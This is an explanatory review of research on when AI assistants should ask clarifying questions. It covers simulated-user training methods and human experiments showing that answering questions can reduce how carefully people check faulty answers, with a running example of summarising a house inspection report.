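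A third set paired tasks with profiles of real people, and the researchers left its requests unchanged. The Qwen agent's reports scored 5.7 for how well they suited their readers without any questions, 6.2 with *IntentRL*'s questions, and 4.6 with the agent's own, so asking badly designed questions can be worse than asking none.

Raising the limit on questioning from three turns to nine increased the share of hidden intents that the model uncovered from 14% to 27%, but lowered the share of its questions that matched one from 43% to 36%. With twelve turns, the model uncovered little more and the reports got slightly worse. Even with nine turns, a model trained to find the hidden intents missed nearly three quarters of them, although the simulated user knew them all.

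### Hiding part of a complete request

M R and colleagues base the reward on the missing information, using image generation as their test case. They start with a very detailed description of a photograph, which a language model splits into separate details. Each detail has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it should affect the result, and a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?"

The method then hides between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and rewrites the rest as a natural request. The assistant sees only that request. It questions a simulated user who has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. Finally, the assistant writes its own description, y, and a language model judge applies the checks. The reward is the recovered share of what was hidden:

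u(y) = Σ wᵢ χᵢ(y) / Σ wᵢ

Both sums run over the hidden details, where wᵢ is the weight of detail i, and χᵢ(y) is 1 if the assistant's description passes the check for that detail and 0 otherwise. If the hidden details have weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the assistant recovers the first two, its reward is 1.4/1.6, or 87.5%.

The assistant holds 32 practice conversations for each request. Training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the conversations that recovered more than the average of the 32, and less likely to repeat what it did in the others. All 32 start from the same request, so details that are easy to guess give no conversation much of an advantage. A full run of 300 rounds, with eight requests each, takes 76,800 conversations.

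The value of the information gained from successive questions adds up to the share the assistant finally recovers, minus the share it could have guessed from the request. Training on the final share therefore also rewards questions that are useful only in combination.

M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it on 78 new descriptions. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail and the simulated user answered them all, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it could ask no questions, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from asking questions rather than from guessing better.

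The researchers also simulated impatient users, who could stop answering at any point. An assistant trained on these users recovered 65.9% of the hidden details from them, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by an assistant trained on patient users. One might have expected the first assistant to do better by learning to ask the most important questions first.

Two other results suggest how the burden on users could grow. The trained assistants' questions were on average 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, and the answers were longer too, so counting questions understates the effort. When the assistants could decide when to stop, they usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. M R and colleagues also tested the method with 76 people, who could stop answering at any time.

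The method weighted every hidden detail equally in its main results and its training. This made little difference for images, where the weighted and unweighted scores were almost perfectly correlated. It could make a large difference for an inspection report, where missing a failing foundation is far worse than missing a dripping tap. A developer could adapt the method by starting with a complete instruction, such as "one sentence for a buyer who can still bargain", and hiding the part about the buyer. The weights would then have to reflect what each finding is worth to that buyer.

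### Working out whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave the model untrained and have it estimate the value of a question during the conversation. Their system, REVOIR, works in these steps:

1. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants, five in one of the experiments, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
2. The system drafts possible responses and estimates how well each would serve the user under every guess. The weighted average is the value of a response.
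3. It drafts possible questions. For each one, it imagines the user's answer under the different guesses, updates the weights, and finds the best response after each answer.
4. It subtracts the burden of reading the question and writing the answer.
5. It asks the best question if that is worth more than responding now, and otherwise responds.

In the house example, this would be the earlier calculation, with the guesses "buying" and "renting" weighted 0.6 and 0.4. But here a language model has to produce the guesses, weights and values itself, and any of them may be wrong.

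One test involved household tasks, such as making an omelet, for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences with roughly a fifth as many questions as a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions in this setting, which satisfied 44%. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than a system that always asked. These results required examples of other users in the prompt. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, still more than the fine-tuned model.

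The researchers also built a version that chooses questions by information gain. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model and no chance for the user to correct the answer, the two versions gave about equally good answers. But the information-gain version asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions, which supports their objection to information gain.

Sometimes a user can correct a response instead of answering a question in advance. REVOIR includes this in the value of responding now:

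V(respond) = value of the response + value of responding again after a correction − burden of the correction

When the simulated user could correct REVOIR's answers, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. In a comparison using a small Llama model, every other method needed more of both. An advantage of corrections is that only users who get a wrong answer have to make them. If making a correction takes 1 point of effort, the same as answering a question, an assistant that always reports the foundation and waits for tenants to object averages 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6, compared with 6 for asking everyone.

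But this works only if users notice that something is wrong. The simulated user works from a known intent and objects whenever the answer fails to address it, while a tenant who reads that the foundation is sound may not think about the heating at all. If tenants who do not object decline the house, asking everyone is the better policy whenever fewer than three in four object. Readers are especially unlikely to correct a misleading summary, because they believe it has covered whatever matters.

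Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary agents that reason step by step before deciding whether to ask. With GPT-5.4-mini set above low reasoning effort, the agents asked very few questions, and their answers did not consistently improve. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers infer that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they needed more information. More capable models may therefore not start asking on their own.

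### What a simulated user leaves out

A simulated user normally has a complete goal from the start, reports it truthfully and never changes it. *IntentRL* defines the user's intent as fixed for the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may give partial answers or refuse to elaborate, and that a shopper's preferences can form or change during the conversation. They therefore regard their results as a probable upper limit.

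In the house calculations, readers could name the wrong decision (e), not yet know their decision (m), or face another one later (q). These tests in effect set all three to zero.

A few of the tests relax these assumptions slightly. M R and colleagues' impatient users stop answering, but the answers they do give are true. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried an inattentive simulated user. They also compared their usual one with human annotators, who agreed with it in 72 of 89 cases about whether to accept an answer, but that comparison checks only whether the simulated user acts sensibly given an intent. The false answers in Sikes and Sreedharan's experiment were accidental.

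Few of the tasks are summaries. Most involve short factual answers, puzzles, plans, everyday advice or images. None of VagueBench's five families of requests is specifically for summaries, and nearly half of its requests ask for consultation or analysis. *IntentRL*'s research reports come closest to summaries, because the writer has to leave out most of what it finds. But the researchers graded those reports against written criteria, and nobody had to make a decision after reading one.

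## Experiments with people: better answers, less checking

Unlike most simulated users, real people may skip a question or tire of answering, and they must then decide whether to rely on what the assistant wrote. Most experiments with people have measured only whether asking questions improves the assistant's answer. One recent experiment also recorded whether people caught faults planted in the answers.

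### Interviews compared with written instructions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had a language model interview people about what they wanted, a method the paper calls generative active task elicitation (GATE). The training methods STaR-GATE and TO-GATE are named after it. Each of 388 people had five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

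Some participants wrote a paragraph of instructions. GPT-4 interviewed the others by asking open-ended questions, asking yes-or-no questions, or inventing test cases for them to judge. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments from the paragraph or the interview.

The score for fit was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual judgment. For example, if it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2. The researchers subtracted the score GPT-4 achieved knowing nothing about the person. They also tracked the score minute by minute to credit methods that learned quickly. To measure effort, they asked people to rate how mentally demanding the task was from 1 to 7.

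Interviews produced a better fit than written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when speed counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, but the group judging moral cases was too small to rule out chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

Paragraphs did worst on email addresses, where they made GPT-4 slightly less accurate than it was with no information. That may be noise, but some people broke rules they had written. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People who wrote paragraphs also tended to overestimate how much they had covered.

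Li and colleagues repeated the experiments with GPT-4 simulating the participants. The simulated participants favored roughly the same methods as real people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgments. A method that works well with simulated users may therefore work less well with people on some subjects.

The researchers also warned that interviews might increase automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. Their experiment could not test this, because participants judged the new cases without an answer from GPT-4.

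### Documents and images

In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024), 65 people used a web page to request 71 one-page documents, including a letter to parents about a robotics club and a letter divorcing a cat. A language model asked three questions about each request, then wrote one document using the answers and another using only the request. The page showed the two side by side in random order so people could compare them.

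People preferred the document that used their answers in 41 cases and the other in 25, with no preference in 5. Excluding ties, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence is modest. Besides the questions, the instructions for writing the documents also differed. Those for the first asked for high quality and original insights, while those for the second did not ask for such insights.

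In 36 cases, people revised one or both documents by giving further instructions. Afterwards, they preferred the document based on their answers in 18 cases and the other in 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Corrections may therefore have made up for some of what the questions would have revealed. But people could correct these documents because they could see what was wrong, whereas a reader may not notice that a summary has left something out.

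In the exit survey, 74% of respondents agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. The questions may have helped these people work out what they wanted, as well as express what they already knew they wanted. 64% felt that the AI was more engaged with their problem because it asked questions. This feeling could encourage people to give fuller answers, but it could also make them less careful with the result.

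The human experiment by M R and colleagues compared good questions from the trained assistant with poorer ones from the untrained model. In each of 456 rounds, a participant saw a photograph, described it in writing, and answered up to 15 questions from one of the two. Participants could stop whenever they liked. The assistant then wrote a final description, and an image generator turned it into a picture.

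| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

Both gains are small on a scale where identical images score 1, but the trained assistant's gain was nearly twice as large as the other. Its advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions and was not detectable when they answered zero or one, as one would expect if the answers produced the gain. With the trained assistant, people answered fewer questions but exchanged more words, because its questions were longer and people gave longer answers to them.

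In training, the simulated users' patience did not depend on how useful the questions were. M R and colleagues suspect that real people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, a summarizer's good first question could lead readers to stop too early. For example, a reader who has explained that they are buying may feel finished before mentioning that they can still bargain.

The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so, like most simulated users, they always knew what they were trying to get.

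### People's own health questions

In the main experiment in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health concerns with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of it trained to ask for context, in random order. The trained version asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the original.

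People preferred the trained version for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it fitted their situation and understood their goals. But they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which assistant they would choose next time. Part of the preference may come from the layout, since only the trained version showed its questions and answer in separate columns. The experiment measured people's impressions, not whether the answers were correct or what people did afterwards.

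Earlier interviews with small groups suggest that where a model places its questions affects whether people answer them. When one version asked questions for at least four turns before answering, all ten participants answered some of them, and eight preferred it to a version that answered immediately. In the next round of interviews, a model placed its questions within or after long answers, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. One thought they were rhetorical. A summarizer that asks "What are you deciding?" at the end of a long summary may therefore get no reply.

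### An experiment with planted faults

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how clarifying questions change the way people check an answer. They gave each of 180 people three everyday decisions from a set of six: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a night in New York, renting an apartment, buying a car, and arranging a group dinner.

Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, one part of the smart lock decision was installation. The instructions required it within a week but left open whether participants would install the lock themselves or have someone else do it.

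Half of the participants received an answer immediately. The assistant first asked the other half for their preferences on two of the decision's three parts, with one question for each. The answer then gave one paragraph to each part, about 200 words in all, using paragraphs the researchers had prepared in advance. If the assistant had asked about a part, the paragraph followed the participant's choice. Otherwise the program chose one of the two options at random.

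Each participant received three answers, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In the group that answered questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other was in the part it had not. The faulty paragraph in the part it had asked about still followed the participant's preference. For instance, someone who chose to fit the lock themselves might read advice to do that, and also that a necessary bracket would take two weeks to arrive.

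The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find each fault by checking the answer against them. Each fault appeared equally often in parts the assistant had asked about and in parts it had not, so a difference between the two kinds of part cannot come from some faults being easier to spot.

Participants then either accepted the answer as it was or marked paragraphs for change and wrote what they would ask the assistant. Two researchers read all 254 requests and recorded whether each named the planted fault.

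### What people accepted and what they missed

Participants accepted 46% of answers unchanged when they had answered no questions beforehand, and 60% when they had. Acceptance rose from 61% to 76% for correct answers and from 39% to 52% for faulty ones. The gap between the two was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so by this measure the questions did not make participants worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones.

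Participants' average review time also fell, from 80.7 to 55.0 seconds, and it fell by a similar amount when the answer had no fault. These times exclude the minutes spent on the questions, so participants may have done some of their thinking before the answer arrived.

For faulty answers, the results were:

| Group and place of the fault | Accepted the whole answer | Accepted the faulty paragraph | Named the fault | Later reported having noticed it |
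|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 39% | 57% | 38% | 50% |
| Questions, all faults | 52% | 66% | 30% | 40% |
| Questions, fault in a part asked about | 60% | 72% | 23% | 37% |
| Questions, fault in the other part | 43% | 59% | 37% | 43% |

Acceptance of faulty answers could have risen from 39% to 52% even if people checked just as carefully. Someone might reject a faulty plan because they dislike the hotel, without noticing that lunch is at the wrong time. If a question leads to a hotel they like, they accept the whole plan, still without noticing the error. The other three columns are better measures of checking. The group that answered questions did worse overall on all three, but the differences could be due to chance.

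The comparison within that group gives clearer evidence. People accepted the whole answer 60% of the time when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of the time when it was elsewhere. They also named the fault less often when it was in a part the assistant had asked about (23% of cases, compared with 37%). Both differences were statistically significant.

When the fault was in a part the assistant had not asked about, people who had answered questions named it about as often as those who had answered none (37% against 38%), with about a third less reading time. They named the fault less often only when it was in a part the questions had covered, so the questions do not seem to have made them careless about the whole answer.

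A developer who surveyed users would probably not discover this loss. The groups' ratings of general trust and of the answers' usefulness did not differ clearly. People opened the sources behind 46% of answers when they were not asked questions first and 37% when they were, a difference that could also be due to chance. But those who had answered questions felt better understood, more satisfied, and less need to double-check.

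### Feeling understood or getting a better fit

Zheng and colleagues explain the result partly through *conversational grounding*, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other well enough to continue. People can settle a point with a question, an answer and a sign that the answer was understood. When the assistant asks who will fit the lock and then bases its answer on the participant's choice, the participant may regard installation as settled, even though the exchange established only who would do the work and left open whether the parts would arrive in time.

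Several results are consistent with this. People who answered questions felt they had fewer requirements to keep track of. Their general trust in the assistant did not clearly change, which suggests they saw this task as closer to finished rather than the assistant as more reliable. But when asked directly, 81% agreed at least slightly that the questions made them trust the final answer more.

People may instead have accepted more because the answers suited them better. The paragraph followed their own choice when the assistant had asked, and a random choice when it hadn't. Readers have less reason to look again at a paragraph that suits them.

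Better fit seems to have removed many of the objections people would otherwise have made. Requests for a change based on personal preference fell from 19% of answers to 11%, while requests of any kind fell from 54% to 40%. Some requests had more than one reason, so these figures do not show exactly how much of the overall drop came from better fit.

The difference between the parts the assistant had asked about and the part it hadn't supports both explanations equally, because the parts it had asked about were also the better fit. Zheng and colleagues say their data do not separate the two explanations, and they think both were at work. They argue that fit alone might not explain why people felt less need to double-check the answer as a whole. This argument is not decisive, since someone who likes two paragraphs out of three may well feel less need to check the third.

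The researchers could help show whether fit alone explains the result by asking the group that wasn't asked questions for its preferences at the end. Because the program chose between two options at random, about half of that group's paragraphs would have matched their preferences by chance. If people missed faults in those paragraphs as often as the other group did in the parts it was asked about, fit would be enough to explain the result. If they caught more faults, the exchange itself probably had an effect.

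A third possible explanation is familiarity, since people who have just weighed two ways of fitting a lock can read a paragraph about it more quickly. This could account for much of the shorter reading time, but it less easily explains why they accepted more faults in the same paragraphs.

There is also evidence that an assistant's manner can affect whether people accept its answers, even when those answers fit their needs no better. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. The chatbot had either a warm or a neutral style. When it was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one, although they were free to look up the answers. Warmth differs from asking questions, but both can make people feel that the assistant is paying attention to them.

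### What this means for summaries

A summarizer that asks about the reader's decision should choose the wrong facts less often, but some of that benefit disappears if readers also become more willing to accept its summaries. In the experiment, readers accepted 39% of faulty summaries when the summarizer hadn't asked a question and 52% when it had. At those rates, readers accept fewer faulty summaries only if asking prevents more than a quarter of the faults. If the remaining faults all concern the subject of the question, where people accepted 60%, asking has to prevent more than 35% of them.

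In the house example, an assistant that never asks gives the wrong fact to the 40% of readers who are tenants. By the first of these figures, asking would have to reduce that share to below 30%, which happens to be close to the 31% limit found earlier for readers who take silence as good news. The 30% figure is only a rough guide, because acceptance in the experiment also depended on people's preferences, and participants did not have to live with the plans they accepted.

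Omissions are probably also harder to find than the faults in this experiment. Zheng and colleagues first ran a pilot in which 21 people each saw one answer that broke a requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six found the broken requirement, but only one found the contradiction. An omission is probably at least as hard to find as a contradiction, because it leaves no statement to check.

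If almost nobody catches omissions anyway, reduced checking could do less harm with summaries, and preventing omissions is more valuable. But a reader who hasn't identified an omission may still vaguely suspect that the summary is incomplete and open the inspector's report. A buyer who has explained their decision and then reads "The foundation is sound" may not feel that suspicion, and may never learn about the asbestos.

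Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check its own work most carefully in the parts it has asked users about, since users check those least. They also suggest following the answer with a question that directs people back to an important requirement. A summarizer might ask a house buyer, "Have you looked at what the inspector could not examine?"

In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. This is another reason for a summary to link to the inspector's report rather than explain how the summary reflects the reader's purpose. The assistant could also name the subjects it left out, such as wiring and drains, which would take far less space than summarizing them.

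### Testing decisions made from incomplete summaries

No one in these experiments made a real decision from a summary that left facts out. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Amazon's AI-generated summaries of customer reviews, has the closest design. It asked 278 people to imagine buying four products, including a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. Participants rated each product three times: after reading its description, after seeing either the AI summary or some customer reviews, and after seeing the other.

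The researchers changed the tone of some summaries, turning praise for a camera's battery into a complaint. The summaries shifted people's opinions and their stated willingness to buy, and negative ones had more effect. People were influenced most by whichever they saw first, the summary or the customer reviews, and only the reviews could displace an earlier impression. People often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. But nobody bought anything, the assistant asked no questions, and the summaries differed in tone rather than in what they left out.

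A better test of summaries would give the same long document, such as an inspector's report with 30 findings, to people who have different decisions to make. Each person would read a short summary, decide, and gain or lose money depending on the result. They could also open the full report before deciding, but this would take a few minutes.

The experiment would need four groups to separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better fit:

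| | Summary written for this reader's decision | Same summary for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks about the decision | Ordinary use of a clarifying question | The assistant asks but does not use the answer |
| Assistant does not ask | The assistant uses a form the reader filled in a week earlier | Ordinary summary |

In each group, some summaries would leave out a fact that should reverse the reader's decision. If answering a question makes people less careful, those who answered one will open the full report less often, even when the summary ignores their answer. If a summary that better fits their needs makes them less careful, readers of the tailored summaries will open the report less often, whether or not the assistant asked them a question.

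A fifth group would read only the full report, to show what people decide when they have all the facts. Having everyone read the report after the summary and choose again would be simpler, but the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that many people would stick to their first impression, which would make the summaries look less misleading than they are.

The researchers would mainly measure how many decisions flipped and how much money people lost. They would need about 230 people per group, each making one decision, to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 39% and 52%. Some participants should bring a decision of their own instead of playing a part. Their later choices would show whether the purpose they gave the assistant was the one they acted on.

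## Studies of whether people can state their goals

In the house example, asking raises the average only if few enough readers name the wrong decision (the share e), and it helps less if many have no decision in mind yet (the share m). The closest measurements of these shares come from studies of shoppers, gamblers and people who write with an assistant. None of these people wanted a summary, so each result needs adjusting for how much the question they answered differed from "What are you deciding?"

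### Wrong answers about a product just seen

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) assigned each participant a product to find, which let them check the participant's answers. Each participant picked a category on Amazon, received a random product from it, and read the product's description. The description then disappeared, and the participant had to find the product by answering questions of the form "Is [entity] relevant to the product you are looking for?" A program took the entities, such as product features, from the descriptions. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the assigned product's description.

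In one version of the system, which corrected any mistakes before choosing its next question, the 53 participants answered correctly 73.1% of the time, wrongly 17.3% of the time, and "not sure" 9.6% of the time. In another version, which accepted answers as given, the 48 participants were wrong 12.2% of the time and unsure 9.5% of the time. Zou and colleagues had removed people who seemed to answer at random, so the rates of wrong and unsure answers would be higher among all participants.

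When the system treated wrong answers as correct, people answered an average of 21 questions per product instead of 11.4. The share who said they stopped because they had found the product fell from 77% to 38%.

People answered a few questions wrong almost every time, perhaps because the questions were ambiguous. A developer could drop such questions only after comparing the answers with the truth, which a summarizer rarely learns. Response times would not help much in spotting wrong answers either, because people took about as long to give a wrong answer (7.1 seconds on average) as a correct one (6.6). They took longer, 10.8 seconds, to say "not sure".

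If readers in the house example were wrong 17.3% of the time and unsure 9.6%, asking would bring 0.731 × 7 + 0.096 × 4.2 = 5.5 on average, compared with 4.2 for always reporting the foundation. Subtracting 1 for the burden of answering leaves 4.5. If the question also leads readers to take silence as good news, each wrong answer subtracts another 2, and the average drops to just under 4.2, so asking would no longer be worthwhile.

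But these rates may not apply to questions about goals. The participants had just read the correct answer, and it stayed the same throughout the search. A reader has no description of their goal to consult, and whether their answer is right may depend on what they do next year. On the other hand, a program had worded the product questions clumsily, and they were about details of something the participant had not chosen. Almost everyone knows whether they are buying or renting, so errors on that question are probably rarer than 17%. They are probably more common for "How much risk can you bear?" or "What will you use the house for?"

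### Overrating what one has said

A reader can also give a true answer without realizing that it leaves out most of what matters. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who described their preferences in a paragraph rated how well they had covered them, from 1 to 7, before and after judging the test cases. The average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for online articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for the ethics of stealing bread. The second rating was specifically about the issues in the test cases, which may explain part of the drop.

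These people noticed the gaps because they saw cases they had not thought of. A home buyer who tells an assistant "I am deciding whether to buy" sees no such cases. Reading the inspector's report would remind them of what they forgot to mention, such as their plan to convert the attic, but they asked for a summary to avoid reading it.

### Reports of one's own reasons

An assistant that knows a reader is buying may then ask what matters most to them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made the classic argument for distrusting the answer, which is that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on explanations that people unknowingly make up, retells Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings and strongly favored the pair on the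 far right. When the researchers asked why, none of the shoppers mentioned its position.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that when people are asked why they like something, they answer from general theories about why anyone would like it. If house buyers did the same, an assistant that already knew the common theories would learn little by asking them.

The stocking study is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason for their choices, and the effect of position can be seen only by comparing many shoppers. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that people who cite the case against introspection misidentify what introspection should be expected to reveal.

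People describe how they chose much more accurately when the options really differ. In five studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people chose between options with several attributes, then said how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The average correlation between the two sets of weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as would by chance.

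*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper on whether people can learn to introspect better, points out that accurate reports need not come from introspection. People may infer their reasons by watching themselves choose, as an observer would. An assistant can use a correct answer whatever its source, but if people learn what matters to them by watching their own choices, a first-time buyer has few choices to learn from. Participants in the five studies reported their weights after making choices, while an assistant asks before the reader has made one.

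### What people tell an assistant and what they choose

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people can tell an AI agent (Claude Opus 4.5) how to choose for them. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for the agent while they could still see those choices. Finally, they chose from 13 new, similar pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agent's predictions.

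| What the agent knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

The instructions therefore helped, but the earlier choices helped more. Two of those choices were as informative as the instructions if they came from the less obvious pairs. Claude's instructions did nearly as well as the choices, so words could convey what the agent needed, but the participants had trouble finding the right ones. But the difference between 71% and 74% is less than one choice in 13, and the written instructions worked better for 28% of participants.

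Participants also could not tell which source worked better for them. When they had to pick one for the agent to use, 56% of those for whom the two differed picked the better one, which is not distinguishable from chance. An assistant that asks readers whether they are sure of their purpose may therefore learn little about whether they are right.

When agents were given both instructions and choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, a Claude agent followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. The harm from a mistaken statement therefore depends partly on which model receives it.

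How general the statement is also matters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed data on 1,396 people who had said how important seven qualities, such as being factual or creative, were to them in AI responses, and had then rated 29,347 responses. The researchers measured each quality from the text of the responses. For being factual, for example, they counted numbers and names. On average, they found no clear sign that people who said a quality was more important to them favored responses that scored higher on its measure more strongly in their ratings.

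These people may have reported their values accurately, since they gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on the qualities they had named. But a word like "factual" does not specify what to change in a text. Concrete requests were more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

A summarizer should learn more from asking a reader "Could you pay for a new foundation?" than "How important is structural soundness to you?" But adding personal information improved predictions of which response someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11. Those people differed mostly in taste, and differences in purpose, such as buying versus renting, are probably larger.

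### Preferences that form during the questioning

An error rate is meaningful only if a correct answer existed before the question. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of evidence that people often have no such answer. When a choice is important, complex or unfamiliar, they construct a preference when asked for it, and the form of the question affects the result. His examples include choosing a job, a surgical treatment or a home.

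The main evidence is the *preference reversal*, in which people prefer one option when asked in one way and another when asked in an equivalent way. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

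Both bets yield an average of 9 chips. The gamblers chose each bet about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the riskier one. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher.

Slovic explains that people who set a price on a bet start from the amount they could win, which is also in money, and adjust too little for the odds. When choosing between bets, they pay more attention to the odds. Economists who set out to discredit the finding found the same reversals in their own experiments. Later researchers eliminated the reversals only in market-like settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A person buying one house will have none of these.

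People's preferences about public programs can also reverse depending on how they are asked. When people chose between two highway safety programs, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

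A house buyer might likewise answer "Would you accept a 30% risk that the foundation fails?" and "What discount would make up for that risk?" in ways that call for different summaries. The buyer forms these preferences while answering, so neither answer misreports an existing one. It may still be clear that the buyer is deciding whether to buy, so constructed preferences are more of a problem for questions about stakes than for questions about the decision itself.

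### A simulated user who does not know yet

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train models to help people who have not formed a goal. In their example, someone who wants a personal essay asks for "a unique tone" but cannot say what that tone is. A very emotional draft feels like too much, and the next one feels too distant. The person realizes only after several more drafts that they want an essay that reveals a lot but stays restrained.

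Earlier methods, including *CollabLLM*, train on simulated users whose goals are complete but hidden. Kim and colleagues' simulated user has a tree of *intents*, or requirements, that run from general to specific. For example, a poem that "includes an animal" may branch into "includes a pet", which branches into "includes a cat" and "is set indoors". At the start, the user has discovered only a few general intents. After each response from the assistant, the set of discovered intents grows by the rule

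I(t+1) = I(t) ∪ {v : the parent of v is in I(t), and the response engages v}

Here I(t) is the set of intents the user has discovered by turn t, and v is a more specific intent. A response engages v if it contains a draft that satisfies v or a direct question about v. A near miss, such as a poem about a dog for a user who would like a cat, also brings the user closer to realizing what they would like, and enough near misses move the intent from "undiscovered" to "emerging" and then to "discovered".

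The simulated user can state only the intents it has discovered. If "cat" is emerging, the user may hint at a smaller animal, and if it is undiscovered, the user can only say that something about the subject feels wrong. A user who has not discovered "cat" therefore cannot usefully answer "What type of pet?" This user is still better off than the buyer who has never thought of letting, because the user at least senses that something is missing.

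The reward for a response is the number of intents it leads the user to discover, minus a penalty for length:

R = |I(t+1)| − |I(t)| − min(λ · max(0, n − τ), 1)

The vertical bars give the number of intents in a set, and n is the length of the response in tokens. For most of the training, τ was 250 and λ was 0.001, so a response of 650 tokens that led to two discoveries scored 2 − 0.4 = 1.6.

Kim and colleagues built the trees from finished stories, news articles and drawings written as code, 500 of each for training. A language model listed what each work did, made the list more general in several steps, and arranged the results into trees, with about 27 intents per work. The researchers then simulated five-turn conversations in which two assistants responded at each turn, and the trained models learned to favor the higher-reward response.

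### Why telling a model to help made it worse

The table gives discovery scores for two small models. The score is the share of intents that the simulated user discovered, excluding intents that all or none of the tested models uncovered.

| Model and task | No instruction | Told to support discovery | *CollabLLM* | Trained with *DiscoverLLM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stories | 38.2% | 37.7% | 37.3% | 42.4% |
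| Llama, articles | 49.1% | 43.6% | 45.8% | 49.0% |
| Llama, drawings | 45.6% | 40.0% | 43.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen, stories | 35.2% | 39.0% | not tested | 45.2% |
| Qwen, articles | 40.7% | 41.3% | not tested | 48.2% |
| Qwen, drawings | 47.0% | 47.0% | not tested | 48.7% |

Telling Llama to support discovery lowered its score on drawings from 45.6% to 40.0%. It mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user could not answer, and each question used one of the five turns. Given the same instruction, Qwen offered concrete options, and its score on stories rose. *CollabLLM*, whose training had mostly taught it to ask clarifying questions, also did worse than Llama without that training.

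A question could still work if it named the possibility, as in "Should it be a cat?" The user had to see the option, but it could appear in either a question or a draft. Offering options at every turn did not work well either. One version of Qwen offered options or asked questions on three turns in a row 43% of the time, and scored only 34.9% on stories. The best version alternated between offering options and developing one of them, because a more specific intent becomes available only after the user has settled the general one.

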